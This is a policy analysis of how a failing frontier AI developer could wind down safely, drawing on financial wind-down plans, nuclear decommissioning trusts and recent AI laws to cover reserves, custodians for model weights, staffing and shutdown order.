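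O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, propose a range of restrictions for a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. A developer could block certain users, limit how many requests each may send, remove features, forbid risky uses or shut the model down completely. In one of their invented cases, a company cuts everyone's hourly limit except for customers approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy companies. O'Brien and colleagues have in mind a developer that still has staff and money. Applied to a failing one, their approach suggests four main choices:

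| Choice | Failures it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full service | a cash shortage or quick sale, with the safety team still at work | needs the most staff and money |
| Existing customers only | a voluntary shutdown, a lost license that allows a transition, or a gradual loss of staff | some existing customers may be misusing the model |
| An older model | a lawsuit or government order over a flaw in the newest model | customers have to test their software again |
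| Immediate stop | a safety team that has left, intruders on the servers, or a model causing serious harm | essential users lose the service without warning |

Continuing full service makes sense when the company has run out of money but nothing is wrong with the model or the people guarding it. It also preserves the most value for a buyer. An administrator should still stop releasing new models and features, because releases would create work for the safety team when its members are looking for other jobs.

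Closing the service to new customers makes the work more manageable, especially if the administrator also removes anonymous accounts and keeps only organizations whose identity it can check. A company that is closing by choice can give these customers a few months to leave. The same approach suits a developer that has lost its license over poor finances or late reports, since its model is no more dangerous than before. The order revoking the license would have to permit the transition.

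An older model is often less useful to a criminal, and customers may still have the prompts and tests they wrote for it. But its refusals may be easier to get around, and if the developer retired it long ago, its filters may be out of date. The administrator should offer an older model only if the company was still maintaining it. If a flaw in the newest model bankrupted the company, engineers also have to check whether the older one shares it.

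Stopping the models immediately is right when continuing to run them could cause a disaster or nobody is left who could notice one. Stopping helps less if the weights have been stolen, because the thief's copy keeps working, though it would make sense if the attackers were still inside the system. It can also cause harm: a hospital may lose a tool its staff no longer know how to work without, and some customers may move to a free model with no monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to arrange fallbacks with customers beforehand and to write the right to restrict access into their contracts.

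Special administration for energy companies puts continuity of supply ahead of creditors' interests. An AI version would need to put the security of the weights and the prevention of serious harm ahead of continuity. Otherwise, an administrator with a legal duty to keep the service running might feel obliged to do so even with too few staff to monitor it safely. The next priority should be maintaining service for emergency services and hospitals. A supervisor would have to approve the list of such customers while the developer was healthy, because in a crisis every customer will claim to be essential. Any reduced service also needs a firm end date, since customers who expect an extension will delay switching to another provider.

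## What would a wind-down plan contain, and who would pay for it?

A failing developer can run a reduced service for a few months and keep its weights guarded only if it has planned the steps and kept enough money to carry them out. The closest existing model is the wind-down plan that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expects from the brokers, lenders and other financial firms it supervises. Unlike a bank's living will, which prepares for bankruptcy or an official takeover, a wind-down plan is for a firm that closes itself without a rescue and must keep paying its bills until the end.

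No law in force appears to require an AI developer to have such a plan. The plan below is inferred from the rules for British financial firms, American clearing agencies and nuclear plants, and is not a published proposal.

### Faults in real plans

Most British firms don't have to follow the FCA's guidance on wind-down plans. But the law requires them to hold enough money and staff, and the FCA can order a firm to fix a plan that doesn't show that it does. The rules are stricter for companies that run pensions dashboards, where people can see all their pensions together. The FCA's *Resolution requirements* (2024) oblige these companies to prepare a plan and keep it up to date.

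The FCA's *Observations on wind-down planning* (2022) describes what the agency found when it examined some of the largest firms in several markets during the pandemic. Most plans were at an early stage, and weaknesses were widespread:

- Many firms assumed that they would start closing with as much cash as they had on a normal day, although a shortage of cash may be the reason a firm has to close.
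- Many firms had no numerical trigger for closing, only general statements. Some had triggers but had not worked out how much money closing would take.
- Firms misjudged the costs of closing, and didn't allow for asset sales taking longer than their cash would last.
- Many firms depended on their parent company for money, staff or computer systems, and stated in their plans that they could close in an orderly way only if the parent was solvent.

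An invented example in the review shows why the timing of payments matters. A firm starts closing with £80m. Its cash falls to £4m by the fourth month, then recovers to £36m as it sells assets. Closing costs £44m overall, but a firm that kept only £44m would run out of money after four weeks. Better-prepared firms forecast their cash daily for the first two weeks, weekly until the end of the third month, and monthly after that.

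The FCA's review of wind-down plans is good evidence that firms plan badly when nobody checks. It can't show how much a better plan would have helped, because the FCA didn't look at firms that had closed.

### The parts of an AI plan

American clearing agencies, which complete trades in securities after buyers and sellers have agreed on them, must follow a more detailed rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2024. eCFR's *Recovery and orderly wind-down plans of covered clearing agencies* lists what their plans must contain, and a Federal Register (2025) notice shows clearing agencies revising their plans to comply. Combined with the FCA's guidance and nuclear law, the rule supplies a model for most of an AI plan:

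| Part | What an AI developer would write | Closest existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | the levels of cash and security staff at which the board must consider closing | FCA guidance, clearing agency rule |
| Inventory | every model and copy, where it is, and what it depends on | EU Code of Practice, nuclear records |
| Critical services | which customers can't switch quickly, and what they would still get | clearing agency rule |
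| Key staff | the posts that must stay filled, deputies and retention pay | clearing agency rule, FCA review |
| Contracts | which suppliers must keep working, and whether they could leave | clearing agency rule |
| Custodian | who takes the weights and who holds the keys | software escrow |
| Order of shutdown | what stops first and what stops last | nuclear decommissioning |
| Conditions on buyers | the security a buyer must have before it receives the weights | nuclear license transfers |
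| Messages | whom to tell, when and by whom | FCA guidance, clearing agency rule |
| Rehearsals | what to practice each year | clearing agency rule |

Under the FCA's guidance, the board decides whether to close the firm, but once the firm reaches a numerical trigger, the board has to show why it should stay open. For example, if closing would cost £5m, the FCA suggests that the board consider closing once cash falls to £5m. A supervisor of AI developers would also need the power to start the plan itself, because a board that has spent years raising money for the next model may keep expecting new investment.

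Shareholders might sue a board that closed a company that still had money. A commenter on *A frontier AI company should shut down* suggests developers protect their ability to shut down before going public. The commenter thinks Anthropic's structure might let it win such a lawsuit but doubts Google could close on these grounds. A board could probably defend the decision more easily if it had adopted numerical triggers for closing years earlier and told investors about them.

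The inventory has to cover permissions as well as copies. Morgan Lewis lists licensed data and software, programming interfaces, and service contracts among the outside components of an AI system. The developer should therefore record which of these each model needs and whether a custodian or buyer could keep using them. Owners of nuclear facilities also have to keep records of past spills, and of contamination that may have spread to inaccessible places, until the regulator ends their license. An AI developer could keep a similar list of past break-ins and of copies it can no longer account for.

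### Keeping suppliers and staff

The SEC requires clearing agencies to check whether their suppliers could change or end a contract because the wind-down plan had started. An AI developer would have to check the same thing in its contracts with its cloud hosts, its outside security firms and, if it runs its own data centers, its electricity supplier. US bankruptcy law generally stops a supplier from canceling because of a bankruptcy filing, but the plan may start months before the filing.

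Some firms in the FCA's review planned to move contracts from the parent company to the British firm once the parent failed. The FCA thought this unlikely to work, because such transfers take too much time and effort during a closure. Other groups had already set up a service company that employs the staff, holds the supplier contracts and has its own money, so it can carry on if the rest of the group fails.

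While it is healthy, a frontier developer could put its security team, storage contracts and wind-down reserve into a company like this. If the developer later went bankrupt, the security team would still have a solvent employer, and the cloud host would still have a customer that could pay. But creditors might argue in court that the service company was never really separate and that its money belongs to the bankruptcy estate. To reduce that risk, the service company would need its own accounts, at least some independent directors, and contracts that it actually follows.

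Under the SEC's rule, the plan identifies staff by role instead of by name, which makes it less likely to go out of date. A developer could list, for example, the five people needed to staff one security post around the clock, the person who approves access to the weights, and a deputy for each. The retention agreements would have to name people, so the developer would need to update them whenever someone joined or left.

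### The order of shutdown

The main rule should be that security staff leave last. The trustee in the *Midlantic* case did the opposite, dismissing the guards while the toxic oil was still there. A developer with twelve months might proceed like this:

1. In the first hours, it stops training, blocks new copies of the weights, and cancels access for AI agents and departing employees.
2. In the first week, it checks the inventory with every cloud host, closes the service to new customers, and deletes spare checkpoints and versions without safety training, unless a court needs them.
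3. By the end of the third month, it has moved most ordinary customers to other suppliers and offered the models to buyers that meet its security conditions.
4. By the twelfth month, it has moved the critical customers and switched off the service.
5. It then gives the remaining encrypted weights to the custodian or deletes them, and only afterwards lets the security team go.

If too few safety staff remain at any point, the developer should skip straight to switching off the service.

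It helps to decide in advance whom to tell first. The FCA has warned that many firms overlook this, according to Reichman in *FCA points to communication failures in firms' wind-down strategies*. It expects firms to tell it at the first signs of failure, and wants them to prepare the content and timing of their messages. A clearing agency must inform the SEC as soon as practicable if it is considering a wind-down. An AI developer should probably tell its supervisor and custodian first, then its security staff, whose retention agreements should already be in place, and then critical customers and any government running the model on its own network. Securities law may give a company with public shareholders only hours between these messages and a public announcement, so the company needs to write all of them beforehand.

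Clearing agencies must test their ability to carry out their plans at least once a year, with their members taking part, and report the results to the board, which must review and approve the plan just as often. An AI developer could try to find every copy of one model within a day, or have its outside key holders unlock an encrypted test file. It could also ask a few hospitals to run on their backup model for an afternoon. These exercises would cost little and would reveal an outdated inventory or a lost key while someone could still fix it.

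### A year of winding down: an invented example

A mid-sized developer stops training and serves only its existing customers for twelve months. All the figures are invented. The second column shows its monthly costs if it switches the service off on the first day instead.

| Monthly cost | Limited service | Service off |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage for all models | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 120 security and safety staff | $6m | $6m |
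| 60 engineers and support staff for the service | $3m | nothing |
| Computing power | $28m | $1m |
| Lawyers, accountants and auditors | $3m | $3m |
| **Total, rounded** | **$40m** | **$10m** |

Each employee costs $600,000 a year, including retention pay. Storage costs $120,000 for the year, or 0.025% of the $480m cost of the limited service. Computing power makes up 70% of the bill while the service runs, and staff make up 60% once the service is off.

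The reserve that the developer needs is:

(monthly costs − monthly revenue) × months + a margin for surprises

If existing customers keep paying $24m a month, and the margin is a quarter of the year's costs, the reserve is ($40m − $24m) × 12 + $120m = $312m. Less favorable assumptions about revenue change it a great deal:

| What happens | Year's costs | Year's revenue | Margin | Reserve needed |
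|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue holds at $24m a month | $480m | $288m | $120m | $312m |
| Revenue starts at $24m and falls by $2m each month | $480m | $156m | $120m | $444m |
| Revenue stops at once, but the service continues | $480m | nothing | $120m | $600m |
| Revenue stops at once, and so does the service | $120m | nothing | $30m | $150m |

A developer that saved $312m and then lost all its revenue would run out of money in the eighth month if it kept the service running. If it shut the service down immediately, it would have more than twice what it needed. So the plan should state how far revenue may fall before the service stops, or how much extra money must be available to keep the service running for hospitals.

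Even when revenue holds up, the service in this example loses money, because it adds $30m to monthly costs and brings in $24m. The $150m in the last row pays for guarding the weights, which protects the public, and anything above that pays for giving customers time to switch. The security cost depends much less on the number of customers than the computing cost does. A giant developer would need far more than $600m to keep serving its customers for a year, but perhaps not many times $150m to guard its weights. That $150m is about 0.3% of the cash that OpenAI expects to use up in 2026.

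Decommissioning costs at nuclear plants suggest that a 25% margin is not excessive. *Assessment of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Decommissioning Trust Fund Oversight* (Nuehring, 2025) compared estimated and actual costs in 62 annual reports on plants that were being dismantled or already had been. Actual costs were higher in 49 of the reports. Some overruns only reflected work done earlier than planned, but in 11 reports the owners gave no explanation, and in seven of those the overrun was at least 25%.

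The example leaves out two large costs. One is the roughly two months' pay that a developer may owe laid-off staff, because US law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. For 1,000 people at $50,000 a month each, this would take another $100m near the start, when the developer can least afford it.

It also assumes that the developer can stop paying for chips it no longer uses. Anthropic has roughly $70bn of commitments due within twelve months, and a reserve of a few hundred million dollars would cover almost none of that. To close outside bankruptcy, a large developer would need contracts that let it hand back unused servers, probably for a fee. Otherwise its plan has to include a bankruptcy filing, which would let it reject the contracts, and the reserve has to be held where creditors can't claim it.

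### How nuclear plants save for closure

Owners of US nuclear plants must arrange funding for decommissioning before a plant starts operating. Decommissioning means taking the plant out of service and cleaning up its radioactivity until the regulator can end its license. Most owners use a trust fund. Kock (2026), in *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Reports*, counted about $84bn in the trusts of 94 operating reactors at the end of 2024 and found no shortfalls.

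The NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning* sets out the terms for owners that are not regulated utilities:

- The money must sit in an account that is separate from the owner's assets and outside its control, usually with a trustee that a government agency supervises.
- The trustee may not invest it in the owner's shares or bonds, or in those of other nuclear operators, except for small amounts held through broader funds.
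- Before most payments, the NRC must get 30 working days' notice, and it can object.
- Until the cleanup is finished, the money may pay only for decommissioning and for running the fund.

Before the NRC wrote these terms into its rules in 2002, its staff reviewed trust agreements case by case when plants changed hands, and set conditions in the orders approving the transfers, according to a Federal Register notice.

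Most of this would suit an AI developer. The ban on nuclear investments would become a ban on AI investments, since a trust full of AI shares would lose its value just when investors abandoned the industry and the developer failed. The notice period of 30 working days would be too long, because a security team can leave within a week. The supervisor could instead approve the first two months of spending in advance and review payments after that. Nuclear owners also get their money in stages. They can use 3% of the trust early on, but have to file a report with a schedule and cost estimate before they can spend another 20%.

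A regulated utility can build up its trust fund gradually because its customers have to keep paying. Owners without such customers must pay the full amount in advance or cover the shortfall with a guarantee. An AI developer would be in the second group, since its customers can leave within a week.

### Shortfalls and misuse

The decommissioning trust for Fermi 1, a nuclear reactor in Michigan, is too small to cover the remaining costs. The NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report Table 2* (2025) shows $3.1m in the trust and $27.5m in remaining costs. DTE Energy covers the $24.4m gap with a $35m guarantee.

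Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania has a larger gap. According to the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees* (2025), its trust held about $360m and should grow to $415m before work begins, but the owner estimates that the work will cost $921m. NRC staff didn't count this as a shortfall because they also consider how slowly the owner will withdraw the money and how much the balance will earn in the meantime. At 2% a year above inflation, the rate the rules usually allow, $415m would take about 40 years to reach $921m with no withdrawals. A closed reactor can wait that long, but an AI developer needs its reserve within months, so a supervisor shouldn't count future earnings.

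The NRC's minimum amounts also leave out the removal and disposal of spent fuel, the part of a closed plant most like dangerous model weights. An AI rule that copied the formula too closely could cover the cost of closing a developer's offices but not the cost of guarding its weights.

Owners have misused trust money, though on a small scale so far. In 2023 and 2024, inspectors found that the decommissioning company Holtec had spent a total of $266,000 from the trusts of four plants it runs on things other than decommissioning. Nuehring reports that the NRC's financial staff mainly check whether a trust holds enough money, do not review in detail how owners spend it, and rarely use the spot checks their procedures provide for. An AI trust would be newer, and its spending would be harder to judge because an outsider can't easily tell whether an engineer spent the week guarding old weights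 or helping with a new product.

### Can creditors reach the money?

| Source of money | Can the developer's creditors reach it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Segregated trust | probably not, if the developer funded it early and an outsider controls it | ties up cash for years |
| Bank guarantee or surety bond | no, because the issuer pays with its own money | the issuer may refuse to renew it |
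| Parent guarantee | no, but the parent's own creditors compete for the money | worthless if the parent fails too |
| First-rank priority in bankruptcy | the law would pay for security before them | no money until something sells |
| Industry levy | no, because the money never belonged to the developer | very few companies to share the cost |

**Segregated trust.** A trust can protect the wind-down reserve from creditors, because property that a bankrupt company holds only for someone else's benefit generally stays out of its bankruptcy estate. Money in the developer's own savings account would be part of the estate, even if the developer labelled it a wind-down reserve. The FCA warns against keeping the reserve at a bank that has lent the firm money, because the bank may be entitled to take the deposit as repayment. If a developer moved its last $150m into a trust a month before filing,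 creditors would probably ask the judge to reverse the transfer. A transfer made years earlier under a legal duty would be much harder to reverse.

The bankruptcy of the Ohio company FirstEnergy Solutions tested the nuclear trusts. In its *FirstEnergy Corp.; FirstEnergy Solutions* (2019) decision, the NRC states that a licensee must keep following NRC rules during bankruptcy, and that NRC lawyers and the Justice Department were working in court to protect the trust funds. Evidently they thought the funds would not be safe without legal action. Holtec International says that if it went bankrupt, its trusts would still be used only for decommissioning unless the NRC granted an exemption. That matches the NRC's rules, but Holtec has an interest in saying so, and no bankruptcy has tested its claim.

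Money outside a trust is less secure. An older report in the NRC's files concludes that the agency has no statutory power to make a bankrupt owner keep spending on safety or decommissioning. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the NRC's 2019 position. An AI supervisor would face the same argument about any money the developer had promised but not yet paid into a trust.

**Bank guarantee or surety bond.** A developer that doesn't want to lock up $600m could pay a bank or insurer to promise the money instead. The NRC accepts such a promise only if it renews automatically unless the issuer gives 90 days' notice. If the owner then finds no acceptable replacement within 30 days, the issuer must pay the full sum into a trust before the promise expires. A bank that lost confidence in an AI developer would therefore either fund the wind-down or alert the supervisor three months ahead. But the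 bank would want collateral from the start, and might ask for the model weights.

A **parent guarantee** could work for Google DeepMind, whose parent, Alphabet, can easily afford it. Anthropic and OpenAI have no such parent, although a large investor could offer a similar promise. The guarantor may later try to escape its obligation. FirstEnergy Solutions proposed a bankruptcy plan that would have freed its parent from further liability for cleaning up coal and nuclear sites, most of which the parent or its predecessors had once run. Federal and state agencies called this an abuse of the bankruptcy system, and the judge rejected the plan in April 2019 (Kowalski, *Coal, nuclear cleanup costs central to FirstEnergy's rejected bankruptcy plan*).

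The NRC also lets some financially strong companies guarantee their own costs. Among other conditions, a company's net worth must be at least ten times the amount it guarantees, according to a copy of the rule on CustomsMobile. A developer would need a net worth of $6bn to guarantee $600m. This is a poor model for AI, because a developer could pass the test comfortably one year and be bankrupt the next, leaving the custodian with only an unsecured claim.

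**First-rank priority.** In the earlier invented bankruptcy, the $300m sale left nothing for security. If Congress put the cost of guarding weights ahead of lenders' claims, the guards would get their $20m and the lender would get the remaining $280m. At present, lenders largely decide which costs are paid before their claims. In the bankruptcy of the drug company BioXcel Therapeutics, the loan terms sent the proceeds of asset sales to the lenders, apart from a wind-down budget that the company had to agree with them, according to Bondoro's *BioXcel Therapeutics*. Priority costs a healthy developer almost nothing, apart from more expensive loans. But guards must be paid every month, and priority produces no cash before the sale, so it works better as a backup for a trust that turns out too small.

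**Industry levy.** If five developers shared the $600m equally and paid in advance, each would owe $120m. If they paid only after one of them had failed, the other four would owe $150m each, perhaps during a crisis that threatened them too. Careful developers would also object to paying for careless ones. A supervisor could partly answer that objection by charging less to developers that passed their rehearsals.

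Customers could pay for the part of the reserve that benefits them. At Peach Bottom 1 in Pennsylvania, the decommissioning trust has $179m for $259m of remaining work, and charges that electricity customers can't avoid will cover the difference. The NRC also accepts long-term contracts in which the buyers of a plant's electricity pay for decommissioning even if the plant stops running. A hospital or bank that wanted a guaranteed year to switch providers could sign a similar contract with an AI developer and pay its share directly into the trust, which would keep the money out of the developer's accounts.

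## Should supervisors require wind-down plans in advance?

California's frontier AI law and the main federal bill contain no duty to plan for bankruptcy, sale or closure. Neither do the blueprints that OpenAI and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in 2026. Arguments about such a duty are therefore inferences, mostly from banking and the failures of other companies. They support requiring a full plan from a few stand-alone companies that hold dangerous, unpublished model weights. For other developers, cheaper rules would provide most of the benefit.

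### What the laws cover

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized" transfer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A sale that a board or a bankruptcy judge has approved is authorized, so this rule wouldn't stop it. A developer short of money could also weaken its safety framework if it published the change and a justification within 30 days. Theft of weights counts as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a company in liquidation that discovered a theft might not have to report it.

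New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its rules on safety frameworks and incidents closely follow California's and don't mention insolvency or closure. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires a large developer to have a disclosure statement before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company's main owners and three contacts, and the developer must renew it when a model changes owner. New York would therefore learn who had bought a model, but the renewal rule sets no security conditions for the buyer.

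Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as largely aligned with the other two. The law's disclosure and whistleblower rules start in January 2027, and its framework and audit rules start a year later.

The three states chose different kinds of agency. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* names the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. New York put its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and closed Signature Bank in March 2023. If a developer failed, the AI office would have colleagues with some experience of closing a company over a weekend.

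U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed it as pending in committee in September. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies New York's rule on changes of ownership and would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order against a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would bind the developer's successors, so a buyer couldn't escape it by acquiring the model in bankruptcy.

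The bill defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, which seems to include selling the weights. The Secretary could therefore probably block a dangerous sale. But an order could only suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use, so it couldn't require anyone to guard unused weights on a server, even though the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storage.

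Another gap in the bill would benefit buyers. Its safety duties apply to companies that have trained a frontier model, but its limits on state law protect any company that owns a model. An investment firm that bought finished weights would therefore have few federal duties, and states could not add new ones on risk disclosure, audits or incident reporting.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to a closure rule, because its duty to protect weights continues until they are public or deleted.

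### What the blueprints leave out

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require companies to secure unreleased weights. It also asks federal agencies to study "model-containment playbooks," the closest it comes to planning for a failure.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* borrows more from banking. It proposes that a permanent team of government examiners, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, inspect each developer's safety practices, but it leaves out living wills and a receiver. Developers would have four business days to report a major change in how far AI automates their research, but would face no similar deadline for reporting the loss of much of their security staff.

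Anthropic and Google also published frameworks in June. Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail safety tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Google's would create an industry body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers under government supervision.

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, describes how a FINRA-like body for AI could operate. The government supervisor could order this body to propose a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and could write the rule itself if the proposal was inadequate. A wind-down rule could start that way. But FINRA doesn't resolve failed stockbrokers by itself, and their customers are protected by a separate federal law and an industry-financed fund.

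A planning duty is useless if it lapses when a developer starts to close, so the definition of who is covered matters a great deal:

| Law or proposal | Who has the main duties | What happens when a developer closes |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | companies that trained a frontier model and, with affiliates, had over $500m in revenue in the last calendar year | main duties end after a calendar year below $500m |
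| FRONTIER Act bill | companies that trained one and, with affiliates, had over $50m in revenue and at least $1bn in AI spending over 36 months | coverage can last almost three years |
| ARI | companies that trained one and spent at least $100m on training in the past year | coverage ends within a year of the last big training run |
| Thomas | anyone who maintains a frontier model | coverage lasts as long as the company keeps the model |

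Under the federal bill, a developer that had spent $3bn a year on AI before closing would stay covered for about 32 months. ARI's test would stop covering the same company much sooner, possibly while it still held all its model weights. Thomas's definition suits wind-down plans best because it would also cover a buyer or custodian that had never trained a model.

### Why plan before a crisis?

Some parts of a safe closure are impossible to arrange in the week of a collapse. The trust and the retention agreements have to exist long before the bankruptcy, and a custodian can't build a secure facility in a few days.

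Contracts also take time to negotiate. The developer, its cloud hosts, its lenders and the custodian all have to agree on who may copy the weights, who pays and who is liable if someone steals them. Once the company is failing, each has a reason to hold out for better terms. The officials who improvised bank rescues in March 2023 could offer public money to get agreement quickly, but an AI supervisor might have none to offer.

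Planning can also uncover things the company didn't know. An engineer who has to write down how to delete a model may discover an old research copy, or a customer contract that forbids deletion. The FCA and the FDIC both report that plans exposed hidden dependencies, though both are assessing their own programs. An inventory of weights and contracts would provide most of this benefit without the rest of the plan.

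A third argument for requiring plans is that they make the threat to revoke a license more credible. Suppose revocation would cost the public $5bn, because hospitals would lose a service and the weights might go unguarded. A sensible supervisor would then revoke the license only over a violation that could cause more than $5bn of harm. If a tested plan cut the cost to $1bn, the supervisor could also credibly threaten revocation over violations that could cause between $1bn and $5bn of harm.

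Fines are not always a good substitute. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $10m a day for defying an emergency order, only about 5% of what Anthropic earned per day in the third quarter of 2026. The bill also provides for up to ten years in prison for willful violations, which executives would probably take more seriously.

However, a wind-down plan also makes it easier to close a developer for bad reasons. Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration shows why a company might worry about this. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come with some protection, including written reasons, a hearing decision within 30 days of a request, and court review of final orders. A supervisor who starts a wind-down plan against a company's will should have to meet similar conditions.

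The bill would also make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If it passes, a later wind-down law would have to refer to it expressly.

### Six objections

**Officials may ignore the plan**, as they did with Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse. Those plans set out strategies that officials had to choose under pressure, and they chose a rescue instead. But an AI plan can consist mostly of arrangements that take effect before anything goes wrong, such as split keys, signed retention agreements and money in a trust. These would still help if the supervisor rejected the rest of the plan and arranged an emergency sale.

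**A plan can give false comfort.** A developer could name a custodian that has never held a frontier model, or promise a level of security that nobody can yet provide. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly complains that the main requirements in OpenAI's blueprint depend on test methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet. Supervisors can reduce this danger by judging rehearsals instead of documents. If the custodian can't open an encrypted test file, for example, the plan doesn't work. Even a good rehearsal can't reproduce a real wind-down in which half the staff have left, so some false comfort will remain.

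Planning paperwork tends to grow, and living wills have cost some banks as much as $105m a year. An AI plan could be far shorter, since a developer has a few dozen important models and contracts, while a large bank can have thousands of legal entities. Ten full-time planners at $600,000 each would cost $6m a year, less than Anthropic earned in an hour in the third quarter. The wind-down reserve would be a larger expense. To limit the paperwork, a law could cap the plan's length and give the requirement an expiry date. Under ARI's proposal, the whole regime would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

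**Small firms can't afford the reserve.** In the earlier hypothetical example, guarding a mid-sized developer's weights for a year took $150m, which is a year and a half of revenue for a company that takes in $100m a year. Requiring the same reserve from every developer would push such companies to leave the market or join larger ones. But exempting all small companies would be a mistake, because they are probably more likely to run out of money. The supervisor should consider how dangerous a company's weights are before considering its revenue.

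**A wind-down plan could help thieves steal the model.** A complete inventory lists where every copy of the model is and who can open it, and a government database of such inventories would be an even better target. In January 2024, hackers broke into a system where the US cybersecurity agency CISA kept security information about chemical plants, though CISA found no evidence that they had taken any data. This risk is a good reason to have the supervisor's inspectors read the full inventory at the developer's office rather than file it with the government. The FRONTIER Act would already let developers require auditors to work on their premises and forbid them to copy anything. An encrypted duplicate of the inventory, with the key split among several holders, would keep it available if the developer's staff left.

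**Lenders may expect a rescue.** If a supervisor lists a developer's services as critical, investors may conclude that the government won't let it fail, and would then lend to it at lower interest rates. A rate one percentage point lower would save a developer with $100bn of debt $1bn a year and encourage it to borrow more. A law can weaken this expectation by stating that shareholders and lenders bear the losses and that the reserve pays for security. It can't remove it, because a government that depends on a model may rescue its developer regardless of the plan. But officials without a plan may have no option except a rescue.

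### Lighter rules

Five simpler measures could replace parts of a full wind-down plan or come before it. All five are inferences from existing law and practice, not published proposals for AI developers.

The simplest wind-down plan is an annual closure statement of two or three pages. The developer would have to name its chosen custodian, say who holds the keys, estimate how many months it could pay for security without new income, and state when it last checked its inventory. This would suit every developer that holds unpublished frontier weights, including small ones.

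New York might soon be able to ask for wind-down plans without passing a new law. The RAISE Act requires the disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office" that runs the program. Developers could argue that this phrase covers only ownership and contact details. The FRONTIER Act might also override the requirement if it passed.

A **duty to give notice before filing for bankruptcy** would bring in a supervisor while the staff were still there. It makes most sense for stand-alone companies, which can run out of money quickly. A state could probably do no more than fine a company that filed without notice, because federal law controls access to the bankruptcy courts. Creditors can also force a company into bankruptcy, leaving it no filing of its own to announce. Requiring notice on the day the board hires restructuring advisers would be earlier and more reliable.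 The notice would have to stay confidential, or it could start the departures it was meant to prevent.

Standard clauses in cloud contracts would help small developers most, because they cost so little. A host could promise to:

- keep the weights encrypted and stored for 90 days after a missed payment
- give the supervisor a list of the copies it holds
- refrain from running, studying or selling the models
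- accept payment from a custodian or the supervisor if the developer can't pay

Storage is cheap, so a host could accept the first promise without much risk. A few large cloud companies serve most of the industry, so getting them to adopt the same clauses would cover many developers. The clauses wouldn't help with a developer that owns its data centers, and they wouldn't keep a developer's security team together.

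A **statutory freeze** would bar anyone from sending weights to a new company or facility for perhaps 30 days after a developer filed for bankruptcy or lost its license, unless the supervisor agreed. Unlike the automatic stay, a freeze would bind the developer and its trustee. It would apply to every frontier developer and cost nothing until one failed.

A law that freezes the weights in place would need careful wording, because a running service constantly copies them onto different chips. It should permit those routine copies and let the supervisor approve, within hours, an urgent move to a safer place. A freeze also provides no money for security, so the weights would still be easy to steal if the guards had left.

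The supervisor could also write the plan itself. In the European Union, public authorities write banks' resolution plans, using information the banks supply. An AI supervisor could write one general procedure and adapt it to each company. It would notice if several developers had chosen the same custodian, and its staff would learn how to run a closure.

This approach suits small developers that can't spare staff for planning, and it would work as a supplement for large ones, but it needs skilled staff. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1m a year, so a team of 20 would cost about $20m a year. That is four engineers for each of the around five frontier companies in the United States. The engineers would still depend on each developer to tell them where the copies of its models are.

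Congress is considering a narrower measure, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. It would require large developers to be able to stop their hosted models or cut off customers on request or in a crisis. Mowshowitz supports the bill in *AI #179 Part 2*. The law firm ZwillGen points out that California dropped a similar requirement when it replaced the vetoed SB 1047 with SB 53. The ability to switch a model off is useful in any wind-down plan, but the model's weights still exist afterwards.

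### Stand-alone companies and divisions

Google DeepMind has a parent that could pay for its closure, while Anthropic and OpenAI do not. A division can't go bankrupt without its parent because they are the same company. If the parent keeps its AI business in a subsidiary, it can normally let the subsidiary fail without paying its debts. A supervisor should therefore ask the parent for a guarantee whether the AI business is a division or a subsidiary, so that a later reorganization doesn't leave the weights in a company with no other assets.

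A wealthy parent company can still close its AI division because it has lost interest, and the first sign may be a hiring freeze in the security team. A wind-down trigger based on cash would not activate in this case. Triggers based on staffing levels and a board decision to sell or close the division would work better.

A division is also harder to separate because its models may run inside the parent's search engine, office software and phones, on shared servers and with shared passwords. If the division is sold, the parent may still have old copies of the weights in its backups. The closure statement should specify which copies the parent would delete and who would check that they were deleted.

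Existing laws are poorly suited to this distinction because they count the revenue of affiliated companies. A small AI team inside a giant company counts as large, although its parent can easily pay for a closure. An independent company with an equally dangerous model may fall below the threshold. For wind-down plans, the requirements should depend on the model's danger and on who would pay:

| Developer | Reasonable requirements |
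|---|---|
| Very large stand-alone company with dangerous unpublished weights | full plan, funded reserve and annual rehearsals |
| Smaller stand-alone company with dangerous unpublished weights | closure statement, inventory, cloud clauses, early notice and a bank guarantee for security costs, with a plan written by the supervisor |
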